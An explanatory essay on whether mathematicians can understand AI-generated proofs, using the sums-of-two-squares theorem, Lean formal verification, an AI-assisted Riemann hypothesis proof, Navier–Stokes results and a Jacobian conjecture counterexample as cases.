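# Whether people can learn to understand mathematics produced by AI, and what easy answers do to expertise

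## What it means to understand a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one by logical steps, so anyone who accepts the starting statements must also accept the conclusion. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people read them, and if a theorem had a proof, somebody could usually explain why it was true. AI systems have weakened that link. They now produce proofs in large numbers, and computer programs have checked every step of some that no person has read through.

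In little more than a year, AI went from solving contest problems for school students to settling problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, models could solve more than half of ten research-level questions. On 8 September, according to Marianne Freiberger's *AI versus mathematics?* in Plus Maths, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000. In November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,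 listed three more results obtained with heavy use of AI: two on fluid flow, and a proof of a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. AI can also rewrite human proofs in a form that a machine can check.

### Two proofs of one theorem

A proof can be correct and easy to follow and still leave its reader puzzled. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) shows this with a fact that Diophantus noticed in antiquity. If x and y are each a sum of two integer squares, so is their product xy. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4².

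One proof needs only school algebra. Write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d² and multiply out, which gives a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c². Now subtract 2abcd and add it back. The terms regroup as

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

a sum of two squares. Anyone can check each line, but nothing in the argument explains why somebody would think of adding and subtracting 2abcd.

The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, and multiplying a number by its conjugate gives its norm, N(a + bi) = a² + b². Sums of two squares are therefore exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Since i and −i behave identically in arithmetic, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so N(αβ) = N(α)N(β). If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), so xy is also a sum of two squares. This proof also shows where the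 odd formula in the first proof comes from, because (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i.

Both arguments make the theorem equally certain. Only the one with Gaussian integers gives most readers the sense of knowing why it is true.

### Formal proofs and Lean

Proofs in journals leave out many steps. An author writes "clearly" or cites a standard result and trusts the reader to fill the gap. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof, which leaves out no steps, as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that software does the checking.

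The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explained in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that a mathematician types in a proof, and Lean translates it down to the axioms and checks that everything follows. A small component called the kernel does the final check. Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that even a small program can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running the same proof through several independently written checkers. A new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's shared library, Mathlib.

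Until recently, formalizing a serious theorem took years of human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can do the same for their own work on a smaller scale. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

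Verification of this kind is very strong evidence that the code proves the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean assert that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any purported proof of it.

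A verified formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written argument published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, as summarized in Leo Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Someone who struggled through the paper would have studied a different argument from the one the computer checked.

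The larger difficulty is that the kernel checks whether each step follows the rules but doesn't show what the step is for. A step that contains the whole idea of the proof gets the same check as one that rearranges a bracket. The algebraic proof about sums of squares has this defect too, but it is short enough for a curious reader to work out the purpose of its steps in an afternoon. Nobody can do that for a proof millions of lines long. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is correct, yet they call its written proof "mostly incomprehensible".

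### Signs of understanding

Understanding a proof may take more than checking every line. Henri Poincaré, whom Avigad quotes, thought that most people want to know why the steps in a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another". In *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, Hamami and Morris (2019) develop this idea into a philosophical account. They argue that a reader understands a proof by seeing the plan behind it, and could reconstruct how someone might sensibly have arrived at it.

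Avigad's own account is broader and easier to apply. He holds that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. A teacher explaining what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can use correctly. A historian explaining why an old result was an advance will describe what it enabled people to do. The account leaves out the feeling of insight, which is an advantage, since people can have the feeling and be wrong.

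Several abilities are especially useful as evidence of understanding, and the theorem on sums of squares illustrates them. A reader who understands the proof with Gaussian integers can summarize its main idea, which is that sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply. She can explain the purpose of a step, such as using the conjugate to split the norm of a product into two norms. She can also adapt the method to a new problem. Replacing i with the square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4².

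She can also predict where the method fails. For sums of three squares, the same argument would need a number system with three components whose norms multiply, and she has reason to doubt that one exists. Her doubt is justified, since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are both sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. Someone who had only checked the algebra would have had to find that example by chance.

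These abilities come in degrees, and it is possible to have some without others. A mathematician may be able to summarize a proof after an hour-long talk but not adapt it, so a report that experts "understand" some machine-made result means little until they show what they can do with it. Avigad also intends his account to cover these abilities wherever they occur, whether in students, research communities or neural networks, but it does not settle whose understanding matters.

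The topologist William Thurston, the usual authority on this question, measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps *people* (his italics) to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejected the idea that they are filling an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". His example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand it as well as know the result, and that doubts about it played little part.

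Thurston also observed that two specialists in the same subfield can often pass on the idea of a new proof in minutes, with gestures and sketches. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper takes hours or days to read, because the author has translated ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Anyone studying a proof that exists only as code has to start with the slow method, working the ideas out from symbols, and there may be nobody who can explain them in conversation.

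Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used some of his work as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says that readers often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had described the understanding a teacher might want for students and avoided the question of whether the published record was reliable. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object to drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions on the nature and purpose of proof are diverse and unstable. Both objections have force. Thurston's measure is a claim about what mathematics is for, which no experiment could confirm. But formal verification has strengthened his case against Jaffe and Quinn. In 1994 he could call formal proofs "out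 of reach and mostly irrelevant". A program can now supply much of the reliability they wanted, while understanding is still scarce.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) works out what mathematicians want besides a proof. He starts with the crudest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adds a stage each time the goal turns out to be inadequate.

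The first step is generation, which means producing proofs. Generation alone yields many wrong proofs, and mathematicians with public email addresses were receiving bad proofs of the Riemann hypothesis long before AI. The next step is therefore verification, by human referees or a program such as Lean. Even a verified proof may be one that nobody can explain, including the people who prompted the AI, so Tao adds exposition, a clear written account of the proof.

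He finds AI systems poor at this. They write clean prose, but they spend too long on trivial steps and rush through the new idea. Their prose can also be too smooth. When human authors find a step hard, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down.

The next stage is acceptance, in which other mathematicians referee the result, absorb it and begin to use it in their own work. Authors can encourage acceptance by writing well but cannot produce it. The last and slowest stage is canonicalization, when the best proof replaces the first one and the result enters the textbooks. The Gaussian-integer proof is the result of canonicalizing Diophantus's observation. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, and he points out that AI systems succeed because of it, since they learned from theories that generations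 of mathematicians had put in order. The work of taking a result from a bare proof to this final stage is called digestion.

Mathematicians rarely had to spell out these stages, because solving a hard problem tended to lead to the others. The solver found a technique, students learned it, and somebody eventually wrote a book about it. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) describes a feeling now common among mathematicians that proofs had always been a proxy for understanding, and that this proxy loses its value once machines can generate proofs without understanding.

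AI has sped up the generation and verification of proofs far more than the stages that follow. In August 2026 Tao predicted that unread proofs would pile up as a result, which he called "proof indigestion", and that mathematics would go from having scarce proofs to having abundant ones. Journals, prizes and hiring committees all developed when proofs were scarce. His prediction depended on AI becoming reasonably good at research, which soon happened. In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Avigad and colleagues found astonishing and important mathematics in the release, but they thought most of the written accounts were impenetrable.

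Tao's November list ranks its results by how fully people had digested them. A proof that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down in finite time had a readable paper and a Lean version. The corresponding proof for the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The proof about the primes existed only in Lean.

Tao holds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even after formal verification. But Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization, and a verified proof already provides much of that.

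### Two questions and a way of measuring

Discussions of AI and mathematics often conflate two questions. One is whether experts with enough time and a reason to try can understand the mathematics that AI produces. The other is whether enough people will keep the skill and motivation to do so. The answers could differ. People might be able to understand every AI-generated proof even as the number who have the skill shrinks, or the profession might thrive but face proofs too long for anyone to understand.

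Case histories of particular proofs can help show whether people can understand mathematics produced by AI. Whether people keep their mathematical skill depends on how they learn and what rewards them, and other fields offer evidence about that. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been, games in which machines overtook the best humans years ago. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, told Quanta Magazine that AI may cause mathematicians to lose their direct experience of mathematical understanding. This worry about skill would remain even if every AI proof came with a perfect explanation.

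A student with a solution at hand will answer well whether or not she has learned anything, so researchers measure skill with an unaided test, which students take without the answers, engine or AI they had during practice. To compare two groups, they report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

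Suppose, with invented numbers, that one class practises with full solutions available and another without. During practice, the class with solutions gets 90% of the exercises right and the other class 65%. On the unaided test, however, the class that had solutions averages 62 points and the other 68, with a standard deviation of 12 in each. The effect size of having solutions is (62 − 68)/12 = −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who practised without solutions did better than about 69% of those who had them. If the standard deviation were 24, the same six-point gap would give an effect size of only −0.25, because it would be smaller relative to the ordinary differences between students.

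## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read through

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how closely the prime numbers follow their average pattern. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics until an AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026. Computers have checked every step of the proof, but no person has read it through, so it is the hardest test yet of whether people can understand mathematics produced by AI.

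Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate, written li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. For one million the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for every x above 2,657 is smaller than √x · ln x / (8π). That limit is about 550 for one million. For one trillion it is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263 in a count of 37.6 billion. Calculations like these always agreed with the hypothesis, but they couldn't rule out an error above the limit at some larger x.

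Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. This sum carries information about primes because it equals the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p. When extended to complex numbers s, the function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. As *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains, the hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. A zero with real part β contributes an error to the estimated number of primes up to x, and that error grows roughly like x to the power β. If the hypothesis is true, the total error stays near √x, while a zero with real part 0.9 would let it grow far faster. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, which describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 and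 so on.

### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published the proof only as Lean code. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the code filled 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and covered both the original hypothesis and the generalized one.

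Mathematicians usually need months to assess a serious proof of a major conjecture, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library needed only a day for this one. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They had applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard had published the week before. The formal statement had to be the right one, and Alpöge had used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem at the end had to be exactly Mathlib's statement, which two independent comparison programs confirmed. Finally, the volunteers had to rule out that the proof exploited a bug in Lean, so they ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of those checkers come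 with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false argument.

All this leaves no serious doubt that the theorem is true. But only the experts who checked the statement needed to know any number theory.

The length of the argument in ordinary prose is less certain. In his note, Alpöge gave it as more than 250,000 pages and said it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty". Three days later he said on X that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge did not release the prose version, so outsiders could confirm only the length of the code. The code is long partly because it relies only on Mathlib. A journal article can cite published theorems, but the code has to include a proof of every theorem it uses that Mathlib lacks.

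Alpöge also admitted that he had let the proof grow because he had decided he couldn't make it readable anyway. He guessed that most of it was unnecessary, and he was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000, and that six checkers accepted the compact one. Shortening a proof is therefore a different task from making it easier to follow, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

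### How the proof works

Readers have extracted an outline of the strategy. It develops an idea from the nineteenth century, when Pafnuty Chebyshev estimated how many primes there are by comparing the size of a whole number with the primes that divide it.

There are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 divide the top of this fraction but not the bottom, so their product, 46,189, divides 184,756 and can't be larger than it. The same reasoning works for any n. The number of ways to choose n objects from 2n is always less than 4ⁿ, so the product of the primes between n and 2n is also less than 4ⁿ. This limits how many primes there can be between n and 2n.

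Alpöge's proof replaces the single whole number with large families of highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. It replaces the number's size with a volume, and its divisibility with an index that measures, prime by prime, how far the functions are from being built out of whole numbers. Two theorems together give an upper bound on the volume. A third gives a lower bound, the many-dimensional counterpart of the fact that a non-zero whole number is at least 1 in size. Both bounds contain the same enormous main term, which cancels when the proof compares them, so nobody has to calculate it. This leaves a limit on the error in a weighted count of primes.

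To make this limit strong enough, the proof passes the functions through a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Each lift adds about the same amount of divisibility, but the loss from controlling the denominators grows with the square of the number of lifts. Choosing the number of lifts that balances gain and loss brings the error down to about √x, and Edmund Landau's classical criterion then rules out any zeros off the line.

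A mathematician who can give this summary has passed the easiest test of understanding. But the summary doesn't explain why the bounds on the volume hold, which is where most of the difficulty lies. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of deep links between number theory and symmetry. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine quotes Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who saw most of the number theory of the last 50 years in the proof.

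The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which compares five proofs written in Lean, two that people found with AI and three that they found without it. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and assigned each part of a proof to a field. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did the sorting, largely from the names of files and results.

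Zador likens the proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through more moves than any person could. On this view, Claude searched widely through known mathematics and needed nothing new. But the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to explanations of the "new ideas in this proof". Zador's map shows which fields the proof draws on but not whether it combines them in a new way, so the question can't be settled until someone understands the proof.

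### The first guides

People began trying to explain the proof at once, mostly with AI. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with Claude and two other AI systems. He restricted the guide to the original Riemann hypothesis and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for those.

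McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists several other efforts to explain the proof from the first ten days. Rubinstein followed his guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the lines of code. Mathematicians want such explanations. Hundreds of them crowded into the lecture theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But a few days after the release, Buzzard said, in a remark McBurnett quotes, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

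One item on McBurnett's list looks like a stronger sign of understanding. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, extended the method to another version of the hypothesis, which covers whole families of number systems, though the result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized as part of it. But this may show only that Axiom's AI can use the method, and McBurnett reports no mathematician who has adapted it without AI.

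Tao saw one advantage in this case: mathematicians can talk to a human author. That matters if, as Thurston observed, specialists can explain the idea of a proof to each other in minutes of conversation. Torres describes months of expert guidance by Alpöge, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts. But Alpöge also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so there may be parts he can't explain either.

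People can start making sense of a proof by Claude before they announce it, as they did with an earlier, far smaller result. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the fraction of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a paper as well as a formal proof, and two mathematicians at the company studied the paper and wrote a concise note for experts.

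### A human proof that people could read

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis appeared, this one without AI. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the problem for more than a decade and produced a 940-page manuscript. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil and Conrad had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, but they released the draft early because of Alpöge's news.

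The proof did not hold up. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to McBurnett, a public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Unless Masullo can prove that step independently, he has restated the problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready, and Conrad has said that it needs major revisions before anyone can judge the approach.

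So in early December the only proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the one nobody had read. Masullo's manuscript is a reason not to assume that a readable argument is safer to trust. An expert had studied it closely for months and was still hopeful, but the attempt to formalize it exposed in days how much was wrong. Because the text was readable, though, the people checking it could identify the step that the whole argument depended on, and Masullo knows what he would have to prove.

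### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is easier to approach than the Riemann proof because people had devised its strategy. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a suitable outside force pushes the fluid. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It came as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text.

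The strategy comes from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing such flows by hand for simpler equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also used their approach, with AI assistance, and announced related results hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026) explained the strategy in a post on the social network Mastodon. One starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple in one place, on a much finer scale. The large-scale flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the large-scale flow. When the ripple comes to dominate, one adds a still finer ripple for it to amplify. Repeating this infinitely many times within a finite period makes the flow break down.

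Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. But Avigad and colleagues found OpenAI's text mostly incomprehensible, and readers can't use the Lean proof to make sense of it, because that proof follows a different argument.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the result without the outside force, which is a harder problem, and experts again recognized the plan. The proof starts with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao called this one of the expected routes to the result. In both fluid problems experts knew what kind of argument to look for, while readers of the Riemann proof had to work out the plan from the code.

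Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. He put OpenAI's 166 pages in the first group and predicted that unreadable proofs would come soon, because a proof checker rewards an AI for correctness but not for clarity. Two months later, the Riemann proof seemed to fulfil his prediction. But within five days Sernau's group had shortened it so much that even the readable edition was less than a fiftieth of the original length, so a proof's length on release is a poor guide to whether people will ever be able to read it.

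### Whether an unintelligible text is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that results like these answer problems without solving them. In the logical sense, they say, a proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check without understanding it. In the intelligible sense, it is an argument whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, share, connect to what they know and use again. They argue that a genuine proof must be both. Before AI, the two went together, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated deduction without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof no one can follow gives a certain answer, but they argue that the problem still lacks a solution. In support they quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered the prize for Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude,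 but also understanding".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply the argument to Alpöge's result and add that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians trust one another constantly, but any of them could in principle check a proof alone.

But being able to check a proof without relying on other people's word is different from understanding it. The theorems in the original version of the Riemann proof rest on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results in Lean. A mathematician who checked one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish in a little over twelve years. She would then not need to trust anyone, but she might still have no idea why the theorem is true. The stronger part of De Toffoli and Duede's case is therefore their argument about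 ideas that people can use.

The word "empty" in their title goes too far. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those results depended only on the hypothesis being true, so they became theorems as soon as the proof passed its checks. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that is certain to be both fast and correct if the generalized hypothesis holds. That guarantee is now unconditional, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof to make it so. Mathematicians also hoped that a proof would give them a method they could use on problems that the hypothesis itself does not settle, and they don't have one yet.

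One could reply to De Toffoli and Duede that understanding may come later. If intelligibility means that someone understands the text today, a correct argument could become a proof years after publication without a word of it changing, which would be odd. The two could answer that mathematicians will learn the subject from a later account based on the 17 million lines of code, rather than from the code itself, and that this account will be the intelligible proof. That answer is reasonable, but it turns their objection into the claim that the problem has no solution yet, which will stop being true if a good account appears.

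Whether one will appear is an empirical question, and two weeks of evidence are mixed. The proof has quickly become shorter, and its outline connects to an idea that students meet in a first course on prime numbers. But AI systems wrote most of the text in the guides, and a fluent guide can make readers feel they understand the proof when they understand little of it. A better sign would be a number theorist who can explain at a blackboard why the bounds on the volume hold and then use the idea on a problem of her own.

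## AI results that mathematicians did come to understand

Mathematicians have already come to understand some AI results from 2026. The clearest case is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. The AI-assisted counterexample appeared on 19 July 2026. Mathematicians had explained it within four days, and by the end of the month one of them had built new counterexamples in every higher dimension.

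The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point with several complex coordinates and compute each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), is also a polynomial map. Every polynomial map has a Jacobian determinant, a polynomial built from partial derivatives, which measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is nowhere zero, the map is locally invertible, so points that are close enough together always go to different places. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. The conjecture is that every polynomial map with a non-zero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse. This would mean that if a polynomial map always sends nearby points to different places, it does the same for distant points.

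The one-dimensional case is easy to prove, and the two-dimensional case is still open. In three dimensions the conjecture is false. The counterexample that Levent Alpöge posted on X sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

X = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

Z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, Anthropic's model, with work leading to the map. Their check, in the proof checker Isabelle, is dated 20 July.

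A reader can make the same check by hand, in two parts. The determinant has to be constant. Very close to the origin the map is roughly (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2, and multiplying out the derivatives shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere else too. Then two different points have to land in the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing x or y vanishes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

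X = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Y = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

Z = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map also sends the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there. A map that sends three points to the same point has no inverse, so the conjecture is false.

### What the check leaves unexplained

The calculation is short and leaves no doubt, but it makes the map look miraculous. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, yet all of those coefficients are zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total that can be adjusted, so nobody would expect to find such a map by trial and error.

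Two days after the announcement, Terence Tao worked out an explanation for himself and published it as *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Other people had already seen that the map had a geometric meaning, and Tao wanted an account with little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible. His starting point is the multiplication of polynomials. Take a linear polynomial L = at + b and a quadratic one Q = ct² + dt + e. Their product is

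LQ = act³ + (ad + bc)t² + (ae + bd)t + be.

Multiplying loses information. The product t³ − t could have come from t(t² − 1), (t − 1)(t² + t) or (t + 1)(t² − t). A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could be the root of the linear factor L, so three pairs of factors give the same product.

Locally, though, the information is preserved. Someone who knows L and Q approximately can still tell which root of the product belongs to L, provided that root differs from both roots of Q, because a small change in L and Q moves the roots only slightly. The scale remains ambiguous, since doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao therefore requires the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. This keeps L's root different from Q's roots, because the resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. It also fixes the scale, because doubling L and halving Q doubles the resultant.

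Multiplication is now locally invertible but sends three different pairs to the same product, as a counterexample must. The only remaining problem is its domain. The conjecture is about maps on ordinary space, where each coordinate can take any value, but here a, b, c, d and e must satisfy an equation. The four-dimensional surface defined by that equation is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space.

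Tao's remedy is to keep only the products whose t² coefficient is 1. This leaves a three-dimensional surface with two equations,

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

For any non-zero a, one can choose b and c freely and solve for d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Either way two free choices remain for each value of a, as they would in ordinary space. Tao then found a single set of coordinates that covers both cases. In Alpöge's letters they are

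a = x, b = 1 + xy, c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z,

and the formulas for d and e also turn out to be polynomials in x, y and z, because the divisions by a come out exactly. The surface is therefore ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise.

The strange formulas can now be understood as polynomial multiplication. The map multiplies two polynomials and gives the coefficients of the product, with Alpöge's Z equal to 2ac, his Y to 2(ae + bd) and his X to be. The determinant is constant because factors can be recovered locally. The three points that landed on (−1/4, 0, 0) are three ways to factor t² − 1/4, namely 1 · (t² − 1/4), (t − 1/2)(t + 1/2) and (−t − 1/2)(−t + 1/2). In the first, L is the constant 1, with a = 0.

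Anyone who has followed the argument can produce new examples. They can start from t² − 1, rescale its factors so that the resultant is 1, and find that (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26) all map to (−1, 0, 0). Someone who had only checked the determinant would have to search for those points.

The remaining miracle was that, of the three essentially different ways to cut the four-dimensional surface down to three dimensions, only one produces ordinary space. Tao confirmed this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) explained it without coordinates. The cut produces ordinary space when it is tangent to a certain curve without touching it too closely. This follows from a general theorem about when removing a surface from a larger space leaves ordinary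 space.

### Who did the explaining

Tao's account was one of several. According to the same August paper, Andy Jiang posted the geometric idea in a comment one day after the announcement, and he too had found it with AI. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and David Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. In Speyer's picture, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao used the idea to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two, including some that send arbitrarily many points to a single point. He writes that the main idea and framework were his own and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. In September Arno van den Essen, author of a 2000 book on the conjecture, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample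 to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains the map less deeply. It identifies simple properties that account for which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. In the account by factoring, those coefficients follow from multiplying out.

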